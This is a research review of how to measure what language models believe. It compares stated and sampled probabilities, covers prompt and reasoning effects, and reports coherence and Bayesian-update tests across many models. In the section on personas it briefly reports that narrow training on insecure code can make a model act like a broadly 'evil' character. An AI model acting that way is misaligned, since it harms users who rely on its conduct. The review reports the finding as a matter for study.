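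Liu and colleagues then mix the two distributions to keep most of the option probabilities' top answers and the general shape of the stated distribution. The mixture has the same top answer as the option probabilities 96% of the time and a distance of 0.34 from the human answers, compared with 72% and 0.29 for the stated distribution. The mixture may be useful for simulating surveys, but they chose the mixing weights to balance keeping the top answer with keeping the shape, so there is no reason to think that it is closer to a belief.

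*BehaviorBench* covers the newest models in these comparisons, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, both from July 2026. In one task, models predict how people play economic games. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between each model's predictions and the human choices, with moves on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Pooled single answers | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
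| GPT 5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 |

The gap between the readouts therefore persists in recent general-purpose models. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, has the opposite pattern. It learned to produce choices like those of human participants, but it is much worse at describing the distribution of those choices. Which readout is more accurate seems to depend on what a model is trained to do.

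Across nine tasks, ranking 17 models by their pooled answers and ranking them by their stated distributions gave results with a correlation of 0.51. Models that did well with one method therefore tended to do well with the other. The correlation doesn't measure how closely any single model's two distributions agree.

### Training a model to sample what it states

Further training can reduce the mismatch, as Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) showed in *Sample What You Say* with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small post-trained model. When the prompt said that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, the original model gave "heads" a next-token probability of 0.678. After training, it gave 0.041, which is still about eight times the stated probability.

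In their method, the model answers the same prompt 64 times, and each answer x earns a reward of

2 · (target probability of x − share of x among the other 63 answers)

Suppose the target is 70% heads and 50 of the 64 answers are heads. Each "heads" then gets a score of 2 · (0.70 − 49/63), or −0.16, and each "tails" gets 2 · (0.30 − 13/63), or 0.19. Training makes tails more likely until the shares roughly match the target. Giving the whole group one score wouldn't work, because the training algorithm learns only from differences in score between answers in the same group.

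Arabi and colleagues report how much further the model's samples are from the target distribution than a perfect sampler's would be by chance. Training reduced the median of this excess distance from 0.48 to 0.10 on most of the training distributions, and from 0.59 to 0.38 on five families of distributions that weren't in the training data. The model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following hardly changed. Training the model directly on the target probabilities instead fitted the training distributions better but lowered its score on the knowledge test by 10 points.

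One of their tests removed the probabilities from the prompt, so the model had to infer them from the balls in an urn or the country of a survey respondent. Training on prompts that stated the probabilities still removed 56% to 69% of the excess distance. The ability to sample therefore carried over to distributions the model had to infer, although the knowledge score fell by 2 points in this experiment.

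They also found that a model can repeat the name of a distribution without being able to give its probabilities. For five of six families, the untrained model correctly named the family and its parameters at least 90% of the time. But when it had to write out the probability of each outcome for unfamiliar families, the median distance from the target was 0.71, as bad as for its samples.

After such training, agreement between the probabilities a model states and those it produces is weaker evidence that both reflect the same belief. The rewards depended on how closely the model's samples matched the target in the prompt, not on whether they matched the model's own statement. The two could agree because the model had learned to follow the prompt in both cases.

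### Which output is the belief?

The most striking mismatches provide the least evidence about belief. In the 70/30 and biased-coin tests, the prompt gave the distribution, so the model could state it by copying. The sampling prompt tests the ability to act randomly, and someone who knows that a die is fair may still be bad at calling out random numbers. A test of belief has to make the model infer the probabilities, for example from 7 heads in 10 tosses.

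Surveys do require inference, but the distribution a model states for a survey is a belief about a population. If a model writes that 40% of Americans would choose B, it is estimating a share, which plays the same role as the coin's bias r. As with the coin, the average estimate of the share should equal the probability that a randomly chosen American would choose B.

Pooled answers can misrepresent a model's beliefs even if each belief is sound. Suppose a model believes that each of the 100 people in the prompts has a 60% chance of choosing B, and it gives its best guess each time. It will answer B all 100 times, even though it expects only about 60 of them to choose B. Greedy decoding loses information in the same way. This effect could explain much of the difference between 0.46 and 0.22 even if the model's beliefs don't conflict.

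Mondal and colleagues take a model's next-token probabilities to be exactly what it believes, because predicting text is a language model's basic operation and everything else it does is built on that. In practice, measuring beliefs through these probabilities also works on base models, avoids the biases of multiple-choice questions, and uses the same probabilities from which the model's actual answers are sampled.

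However, these are probabilities of text, and they may favour one face of a die only because writers mention it more often. The post-training results are also a problem for this view, which implies that OLMo's beliefs about distributions in its own prompt got worse at every stage of training.

The opposite view treats the stated distribution as what the model knows and the sampled answers as what it does. Jang and colleagues, Meister and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all use language like this. Their main evidence is that stated distributions are closer to the truth than sampled answers. But a model's beliefs can be wrong, so the more accurate distribution isn't necessarily the one that reports them faithfully. In some tests, such as the dice with partial information, the stated distributions are no more accurate. Post-training also shapes the stated percentages as well as the sampled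 answers, so there is no special reason to consider the percentages sincere.

A third possibility is that both outputs are distorted reports of one belief. This fits the collapse to a single answer well, because post-training could have changed only how the model reports the belief. If the two outputs had different top answers, that would be much stronger evidence against a single belief, provided the prompts ask about the same thing. A fair test would ask about one respondent drawn at random from a country, once for a single answer and once for the probability of each answer. It would also vary the order of the options and repeat each prompt to find out how often the top answer changes by chance.

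## Does the question change the belief it is meant to measure?

The question is part of the model's context, so two questions about the same coin put the model in two different states. Each question might create the belief that the model then reports. Even a wording that carries no evidence about the coin could do this, because it can still change what the model computes. If this happens, we would be wrong to assume that two prompts measure the same belief when we compare them.

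How a question can affect the model's processing depends on whether it comes before or after the evidence. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that a model stores information about each token as it processes it, and later tokens retrieve what is relevant to them but can't change what is already stored. If the record of tosses comes before the question, the model stores the same information about the tosses whatever the question is, and the question only affects what it retrieves. If the question comes first, it can affect how the model processes every toss. Smolin and Wilder put the request before the patient's details in their kidney-disease prompts, so each of the 16 requests could change how the model processed the same details.

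### A belief relative to a protocol

Engineers sometimes use a language model as a *surrogate*, which predicts the results of expensive experiments from the few they have already run. An optimisation program then uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next experiment. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) studied how the way of asking affects these predictions. They gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other positions. In the *pointwise* version, each request covers one position in a fresh context. In the *joint* version, one request lists all the positions and the model answers with a list of heights.

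They call the result a *protocol-conditioned surrogate belief*:

B(y) = P(y | x, D, p, π)

Here y stands for the predicted heights, x for the positions, D for the observed points, p for the text of the prompt and π for the query protocol, which is either pointwise or joint. B may change if p or π changes, even when D stays the same. Lei and Cooper use "belief" only for the predictions that the optimiser receives, not for anything inside the model.

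For two positions, the two protocols give

pointwise: P(y₁, y₂) = P(y₁) · P(y₂)

joint: P(y₁, y₂) = P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁)

Pointwise answers are independent by construction, like single tosses sampled in fresh contexts, so they can't show whether, under the model's beliefs, a high value at one position makes a high value at the next more likely. The two protocols could give the same distribution at every position and still give different distributions for the curve's average height.

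Lei and Cooper first varied how much information the prompt gave about the curve's shape. Naming the right family of functions, such as quadratic or sinusoidal, made the predictions more accurate and more often of the right shape, while naming a wrong family made them less accurate and less often of the right shape. Describing the function only as "nonlinear" barely affected accuracy but sometimes changed the model's confidence.

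These shifts are consistent with the model having a single belief. The statement "The underlying function is quadratic" is evidence, and a Bayesian who trusts the prompt should use it, even when it is false.

The warnings are a better test. In one version of the prompt, Lei and Cooper warned that the description was underdetermined and that many functions of the stated family could fit the points. This is true of any two points on such a curve, so the warning shouldn't change the predictions of an ideal reasoner who already knows the family. As a control, they used another version warning that colour, texture and smell can matter when discussing food. They collected 50 answers per condition at temperature 1.

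With pointwise questions, the relevant warning spread the predictions out, but the food warning left them close to those made with no warning. So the effect came from the warning's content, not just from adding a sentence. Both warnings had less effect with joint questions. The joint answers formed smoother curves but fitted the observed points less well, because each height depended on the heights the model had already written.

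To see where the relevant warning increased the spread of the model's answers, Lei and Cooper computed how much the functions that still fit the data differ at each position, and correlated this with the model's uncertainty there. Without a warning, the rank correlation was often weak or even negative. The relevant warning raised it for pointwise questions, so the model became less certain mainly where the functions differed more. If the warning had only told the model to vary its answers, it wouldn't obviously have had this effect. The model seems to have had information about the ambiguity that its answers to the neutral prompt didn't show, though this doesn't settle whether the warning changed a belief or only led the model to express it.

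The differences also affected decisions. Lei and Cooper used GPT-4o's predictions to search for the minimum of Branin, a standard test function, without naming it in the prompt. Pointwise predictions led to better choices than a conventional statistical surrogate did, but this advantage disappeared when Lei and Cooper moved the minima from their usual places. The model had apparently relied on a prior that suited the familiar version of the function. Pointwise questions did better than joint ones, and the warning helped further on the altered function.

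When a different model was used to tune a machine-learning program, it also made faster early progress with pointwise questions than with joint ones, though a conventional optimiser had the best final result. In a battery-design task, the pointwise prompts did best. The "warning" helped there too, but it included general advice about electrode design, so it was not the same test. Each condition had only ten runs.

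The way stated probabilities respond to new evidence depends on the protocol as well. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of candidate answers before and after showing them an outside signal, such as a verifier's scores. A simple formula fitted the changes fairly well:

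log(new probability) = α · [log(old probability) + log(signal)] + constant

If α = 1 and the signal is a likelihood, this is Bayes' rule. But α varied with the prompting condition, so Farmer and colleagues treat it as a description of that condition rather than a fixed property of the model.

### How far does a rewording move the answer?

Yamin and colleagues compared two wordings of a request for a medical probability, keeping the patient's details the same. One wording was plain, and the other began by saying that the estimate would be scored by its squared error, a rule that rewards honest forecasts. They tested both on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions.

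Averaged over all models and tasks, answers to the plain wording had a standard deviation of 0.097, and the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two wordings was 0.123. These averages do not show that rewording adds disagreement beyond the noise. Two independent answers to the *same* prompt, each with standard deviation s, typically differ by √2 · s, because both are noisy. For s = 0.097 that is 0.136, which is already larger than the difference between the wordings.

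According to the published formula, the 0.123 compares single answers from the same repetition. If it compared averages of five answers instead, chance would produce a difference of only √(2/5) · s, or 0.061. The last two columns show the difference that chance alone would produce in each case, if both wordings are equally noisy.

| Model | Spread within one wording | Difference between wordings | Chance, single answers | Chance, averages of five |
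|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.126 | 0.056 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.156 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.128 | 0.057 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.136 | 0.061 |
| All | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.136 | 0.061 |

The figures don't quite fit the formula. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the difference between wordings is smaller than the spread within one wording. Independent single answers would produce that only by chance, because the noise in either answer alone would make the difference at least as large as the spread. Perhaps the calculation used averages, or the answers weren't independent.

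Llama's difference of 0.218 is well above both chance levels, so the conclusion about it holds either way. On the diabetes task, its answers varied by only 0.040 when the wording stayed the same but differed by 0.252 between the two wordings. For the other three models, the table is compatible with either no effect of wording or a moderate one. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort has the smallest difference, about a third of Llama's.

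The effects are larger when models grade text. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five versions of each grading instruction, which human annotators rated as describing much the same task. For example, one version asked whether a reply was "understandable" and another whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". The researchers measured agreement between grades using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the same instruction was repeated. When the wording changed, it averaged 0.40 across models and types of task, though another average in the paper is 0.24. People who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

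These results are grades, not probabilities, and the method exaggerates small shifts in probability. Subasic and colleagues set the temperature almost to zero, so if a new wording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes from "yes" every time to "no" every time. The low temperature also makes repeated answers to one wording look very stable. When the researchers repeated identical instructions at a temperature of 0.7, agreement was only 0.39, about as low as between different wordings. The wording often changes the grade, but the underlying probabilities may change very little.

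### Reasoning branches

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The program samples that text at random, so the context before the final question can differ between two runs of the same prompt.

Smolin and Wilder measured the effect in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 by branching. They asked each model how likely something was, such as a certain patient having kidney disease, and requested its reasoning but no number. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case, and after each one they asked for a probability five separate times. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers for each model in each of three domains.

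Within a case, about half of the variance in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning they followed. For example, if the 25 answers about one patient have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average answers for the five pieces of reasoning have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and so do the answers that follow the same piece of reasoning.

In a second experiment, they sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and followed each with all 16 of their usual requests. Stated probabilities and decisions predicted each other better, sometimes substantially, when both followed the same piece of reasoning. But answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still had some predictive value, so different pieces of reasoning about one case tend to lead to beliefs that have much in common.

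The answers in a branch probably agree partly because they all copy a phrase such as "fairly unlikely" from the shared text. This doesn't make the measurement meaningless, because the text also affects the decisions, and Smolin and Wilder require that a belief predict decisions.

The result means that when a model reasons first, the variation between repeated runs that sets the noise floor comes partly from noise in reporting and partly from runs reaching different beliefs about the same patient.

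Differences in belief between runs also affect tests that compare stated probabilities with decisions. Yamin and colleagues elicit the two in separate contexts. Suppose the model reasons its way to a slightly different belief in each run, states it accurately, and acts on it perfectly. A decision from one run can still contain information about the patient that the stated probability from another run lacks. A researcher using the test would wrongly conclude that the model had information it left out of its stated probability. Branching avoids this problem because the researcher fixes the reasoning first, then asks for the probability in one copy of the context and the decision in another.

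### Weights, conversations and personas

If different runs can hold different beliefs, it matters which entity has the belief that a prompt measures. Beckmann and Butlin favour the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in a single conversation. They prefer it to the model's fixed parameters, or *weights*, because these don't change during a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different contexts. They also prefer it to a physical machine, because one conversation may run on servers in several states, each of which handles many conversations at once.

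The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the *thread*, which continues even if the company switches models mid-conversation. Jonathan Birch rejects all of these because he thinks the computations for successive tokens are too loosely connected for anything to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored information connects them closely. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

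The branching results fit fairly well with the view that the virtual instance holds the belief. The weights alone don't determine the belief, since two conversations with the same weights and the same patient can lead to different beliefs. But the weights do influence it, because otherwise one branch wouldn't help to predict another. A researcher can describe the belief of the weights as the distribution of beliefs across branches, or as the average of that distribution. If five branches settle on 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the average is 0.34, although no branch holds that belief. The average is the right quantity for predicting how a model will treat many similar patients, but a researcher who wants to know whether a particular answer was a lie needs the belief in that conversation.

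Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates, a persona within one conversation and a persona across all of a model's conversations. By default, a post-trained model plays a helpful assistant, and researchers have found directions in its activations that correspond to such characters. Training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can make it behave like a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. If personas hold beliefs, a prompt that begins "You are a cautious doctor" may measure that persona's belief rather than distort the assistant's. Researchers could test this with the branching design by running several conversations per persona and measuring how much of the variance the persona explains beyond what the conversation explains.

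### Does averaging over paraphrases help?

If every wording adds its own error, averaging over many wordings looks like the obvious remedy. How well it works depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If each of K answers has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average = σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ) / K]

With independent errors, averaging 20 answers reduces the typical error by 78%. With a correlation of 0.95, it reduces it by about 2%.

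Zou and Liu (2026) measured these correlations in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* They asked models to predict the coefficients of regression models, such as how strongly a house's size affects its price, and mostly compared the answers with coefficients fitted to the full data. The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across paraphrases. Averaging 20 answers to one prompt did not improve accuracy, nor did averaging 60 answers from 20 paraphrases. Most of these tests used one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the results may not hold for stronger models.

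Much of the shared error arose because the models answered a different question. A regression coefficient is the effect of one feature with the others held fixed, but the models tended to give the effect of each feature alone. On one housing dataset, this mistake accounted for 97% of the squared error. Paraphrasing the question won't correct such a misunderstanding if every version uses the same technical term.

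But Zou and Liu measure errors against the truth, not against the model's belief. If a model firmly believes something false and reports it faithfully, its errors across paraphrases will be almost perfectly correlated. We'd therefore expect the high correlations they found whether the model is accurately reporting a mistaken belief or the same distortion affects all its answers, and paraphrases can't distinguish the two.

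Averaging can still remove errors that differ between wordings, such as a preference for whichever option is labelled A, if the labels change between prompts. It made the grades in the study by Subasic and colleagues more stable, and a selective version kept 86% of the full robustness while using about twice as much compute as a single prompt, instead of five times as much. But treating the answers as independent evidence understates any error they share. Suppose each answer has a standard error of 0.10, nearly all of it shared. Pooling 20 of them as independent would give a standard error of 0.022, while the real error stays close to 0.10. Zou and Liu prove that, with a fixed shared bias, the resulting intervals almost never contain the true value when there are enough answers. They recommend keeping the spread of the individual answers instead.

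Asking for several estimates in one reply is a different procedure, because each estimate can depend on the ones before it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compares one direct answer with five weighted estimates. In one example, a model estimated the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its direct answer was 2%, and its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

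The agreement wasn't this close on every task. In another test, the model learned that an outcome had occurred and then had to estimate its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 percentage points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by about 4.

Jhang also separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. One prompt asked for five estimates, and another asked for five estimates with weights. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. But in the replies that included weights, the weighted and plain averages of the five estimates differed by less than 0.1 points. The request therefore changed the estimates themselves, and a researcher can't predict its effect by weighting the answers to a prompt that didn't ask for weights.

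## Do a model's separate probability answers fit one distribution?

Filbry and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 32B about the 2028 US presidential election in two separate conversations. It gave a Democrat a 60% chance of winning in one and a non-Democrat a 50% chance in the other. Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. The model's answers add up to 110%, so they are incoherent, meaning that no single probability distribution contains both.

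### A guaranteed loss

Someone who treats 0.6 and 0.5 as fair prices will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar if a Democrat wins, and 50 cents for a ticket worth 1 dollar if anyone else wins. Together the tickets cost 1.10 dollars and pay 1 dollar, so the buyer loses 10 cents whoever wins. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each fair by the bettor's own probabilities but certain to lose money overall. If the two probabilities summed to 0.9, the bettor would lose 10 cents by selling both tickets instead.

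Breaking other rules of probability also allows a Dutch book. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass, a region in eastern Ukraine, at the end of October 2026. In another conversation, it gave an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75%. A bookmaker could buy a ticket on the first outcome from the model for 60 cents and sell it a ticket on the second for 80 cents. The bookmaker would keep the 20-cent difference whatever happened, because the first ticket pays whenever the second does. In general, a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when it breaks one of the rules. The bets only show that the probabilities are inconsistent, so it doesn't matter here whether a model cares about money.

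Answers that faithfully report a single posterior are coherent, because each one is an event's probability given the unknown facts θ, averaged over the same distribution of θ. For every value of θ, the probabilities of A and not-A sum to one, so their averages do too. If A can only happen when B does, A is at most as likely as B for every θ, and therefore on average.

Incoherent answers don't prove that a model lacks a posterior, because distorted or noisy reports, or different beliefs in different conversations, can also make answers incoherent. Yamin and colleagues add that an agent can truthfully report incoherent beliefs. Only this last explanation means that the model has no posterior within a single context.

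### Incoherent answers from a coherent belief

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, ran an early test on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They asked for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England, and of their combinations. They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that should give zero:

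- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs averaged near zero. Sums with one extra plus sign were too high, and those with two extra were higher still. People's answers show the same pattern. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

One explanation assumes a perfectly coherent belief. In the *Bayesian Sampler*, a theory of human judgment, a person doesn't read off the underlying probability p but draws N imaginary samples from it and combines them with a prior Beta(β, β). The average answer is then

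N/(N + 2β) · p + β/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8p + 0.1. The underlying probabilities cancel in every sum, but each answer also contains a constant 0.1. The first sum above adds two of these constants and subtracts two, so they cancel as well. The second adds one more than it subtracts, which leaves 0.1, and a sum that adds two more than it subtracts leaves 0.2.

The function 0.8p + 0.1 is an increasing report function, so these violations are compatible with a single belief. They are weak evidence for the Bayesian Sampler in particular. A rival theory in which each sample has a 10% chance of being misread also gives 0.8p + 0.1, and Zhu and Griffiths say that their results don't distinguish the two. A model that always answered 0.5 would also produce deviations that grow with the number of extra plus signs.

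Checking only whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 would miss this distortion, because (0.8p + 0.1) + (0.8(1 − p) + 0.1) = 1. For the same reason, the distortion can't explain Qwen's answers of 60% and 50%, which add up to 110%.

### Separate conversations and a single one

Filbry and colleagues built their tests from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. They wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules:

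- The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one.
- A narrower event can't be more likely than a wider one that includes it. Each scenario has six thresholds, such as shares of Donbass from 70% to 95%.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B each gave one number per question at temperature 0.7. When each question was in a separate conversation, the answers broke the rule being tested in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the related questions came one after another in the same conversation, violations fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

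Chance could explain much of the first result, because even a tiny deviation counts as a violation. Suppose a model has a stable belief but writes 0.30 half the time and 0.35 the other half. Two descriptions of the same event will get different answers in half of all scenarios. The rule about thresholds is even easier to break by chance. If the six beliefs are 5 percentage points apart and each answer has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, at least 74% of scenarios will contain a violation.

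*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a test that allows for noise. It assumes that a stated probability p has an error with variance σ²p(1 − p) and asks whether a violation is too large for such errors to explain. Under this assumption, the sum of the answers for an event and its opposite has a standard deviation of

σ · √(2p(1 − p))

If each answer has a standard deviation of 0.10 near p = 0.5, the sum of two answers has a standard deviation of 0.14, and Qwen's excess of 0.10 is unremarkable. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't, which sum to 1.23. With the same noise, the sum would differ from 1 by at least 0.23 in about one pair in ten. Filbry and colleagues didn't repeat their questions to measure the noise, so we can't say how many of the violations they found are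 larger than noise would explain.

Some pairs also describe slightly different events. A court can block voting restrictions temporarily without striking them down, so a careful forecaster could give "block" a higher probability. Gemma did the opposite, giving 60% to "block" and 70% to "strike down".

Filbry and colleagues mention Simon Goldstein's more general argument that language models can't be ideally rational because they sample the probabilities they state. This seems right about the outputs, since a model that answers the same question with 0.30 one time and 0.35 another will sometimes contradict itself, even if its underlying belief is coherent. But measuring that belief doesn't require the model to be ideally rational. If the sampling noise averages to zero, the mean of many answers can still recover a coherent belief.

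### Shared belief or adjusted answers?

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no common representation that persists between conversations. Their evidence is that the same models become coherent when they can see their earlier answers.

But a model that can see its earlier answers can give coherent ones without having a belief. After writing 0.35 for a blockade of Taiwan, it can subtract that from one to get 0.65 for no blockade. A model that picked its first number at random could pass the test this way. The results also fit a third explanation, that the model has the same belief in every conversation but adds different random noise each time it reports it. Within a single conversation, it would make the second answer consistent with the first, including the noise.

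*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* describes a similar failure in systems that divide a question among several components. Each component can be coherent by itself, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can still sum to more than twice what they should. The paper attributes this to the fact that each component receives only part of the problem. This supports the idea that visible answers matter, but it doesn't support any particular view of what the model believes.

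A model can also change its belief without contradicting its earlier statements. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency in a game where the model secretly picks an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model is *externally* inconsistent if its answers contradict each other, and *implicitly* inconsistent if it switches to a different object while its answers remain compatible, for example from a violin to a cello after saying only that the object has strings.

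To test for adjustment, researchers could edit the conversation so that the model's first answer is 0.60 instead of 0.35, then ask for the probability of no blockade. An answer near 0.40 would show that the model adjusts to the edited number, while an answer near 0.65 would suggest that it relies on something else. The first result wouldn't rule out a belief, though, because a model might reasonably treat its apparent earlier answer as evidence.

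### Do the parts add up to the whole?

Separate conversations can produce coherent answers, as Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found with newer models. The test uses the *law of total probability*, which says that the probability of X is the average of its probabilities under each possible state z, weighted by how likely each state is:

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives their track records and how often each kind is right. From this evidence, one newspaper has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so its overall chance of closing is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate call, so no prompt included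 its other answers.

Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the one computed from the parts in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Potash also asked some items in three wordings. If σ² is the variance of the gap between wordings, the persistent part is

√(average of (mean gap)² − σ²/3)

where the mean gap for each item is taken over its three wordings. Subtracting σ²/3 removes the noise that is still left in an average of three, so a noisy but coherent model scores about zero.

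| Model | Average gap | Noise from rewording | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
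| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The persistent gap is a root-mean-square over a subset of items, so a few large errors can push it above the average gap, as they do for DeepSeek. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap. Most of GLM's gap is noise that would average out over repeated questions, but much of Gemini's remains when the wording changes.

For the two most coherent models, the direct answer and the computed one differ by less than 2 percentage points on average. The models keep nothing from one call to the next, so they can't adjust an answer to fit the others. Separate answers can therefore be nearly coherent even without a persistent representation.

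This doesn't refute Filbry and colleagues' explanation for their forecasting questions. Potash's prompts contain all the evidence each time, and some items are plain calculations that every model gets almost exactly right. The harder items describe the reliability of sources only in words such as "almost always" and ask about claims with several linked parts. On these, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.23 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, so the best models must be turning words into numbers in much the same way in every call. A forecasting question supplies no evidence, so a model has to come up with its own considerations in each conversation and may well reach different beliefs. Nobody has run both tests on the same models.

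A single increasing report function doesn't easily explain the persistent gaps. They vary from item to item, with little shared direction within a model, so no fixed correction removes them. Sometimes a model answers a different question from the one asked. One item asked how many batteries would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the share that kept their capacity among the batteries technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its answers about the parts of the problem implied the correct figure, 0.605.

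*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* applies the law of total probability to groups of people. Suppose a model estimates that 70% of people under 40 and 30% of older people agree with a claim, and that 40% of the population is under 40. Its answer for the whole population should be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30%, or 46%. The paper splits populations into smaller and smaller groups and finds widespread violations of this rule, even in state-of-the-art models. When the models answer in the role of particular kinds of people, the totals computed from small groups are often closer to human data than the direct answers, a pattern the paper calls the *macro fallacy*. The answers about small groups seem to draw on information that the models don't use when asked about the whole population.

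### Does evidence move the answers as Bayes' rule requires?

Bayes' rule is another coherence condition. It relates a model's answers before and after it sees some evidence to its answers about how likely that evidence was.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested it on the token probabilities of base models. For example, they measured how the words "I prefer reading social observers" changed the odds that the next sentence named Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare as the writer's favourite author. They compared this change with how much more likely the same words were after Austen's name than after Shakespeare's. For a perfect Bayesian, the two are equal:

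change in log-odds = log [P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)]

Over 6,460 such comparisons per model, the correlation between the two sides rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. But every model's odds changed too little in response to the evidence. The slope for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.46, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 2.9 on average. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope, and Imran and colleagues suspect that the slope is low partly because the evidence phrases were much less probable than the names.

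Even a perfect predictor of text might fail this test. The likelihood comes from a text that names the author first, and the posterior from a text that names the author last. If writers choose the order for a reason, the two texts are different events and Bayes' rule doesn't connect them exactly.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested seven post-trained models on records from a diabetes dataset. They showed a model a random part of a patient's measurements and read the probability it gave to the option "diabetic". They then revealed the remaining measurements in the same conversation and read the probability again. They also asked the model how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to compute what the second probability should have been. The mean squared difference between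 the actual and computed probabilities was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other models, so typical gaps ranged from 0.24 to 0.50.

Gaps this large can come from the report function alone. Suppose evidence multiplies the odds by 2.25, and a model's belief rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If its option probabilities cube the odds, as sampling at T = 1/3 did in the coin example, the researcher sees 0.23 before the evidence and 0.77 after it. Applying Bayes' rule to the 0.23 gives 0.40, so the model seems to be off by 0.37 even though it updated correctly.

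However, a distortion that keeps the order of the answers can't explain all of the results. For every model except GPT-4o, the answer after all the measurements predicted the diagnosis worse than both the answer after only some of them and the posterior computed from the model's own prior and likelihoods.

### Reasoning and code

Filbry and colleagues found that models update much better when they can reason first. One test is a game of 20 questions about animals. The model judges how well each candidate animal fits all the answers so far, and the researchers compare this with the product of its probabilities for the separate answers. If the model gives each of ten answers a probability of 0.9 for a penguin, the product is 0.35. The researchers then rescale the values for all the candidates to sum to one. The other test is the protein task, in which the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihoods.

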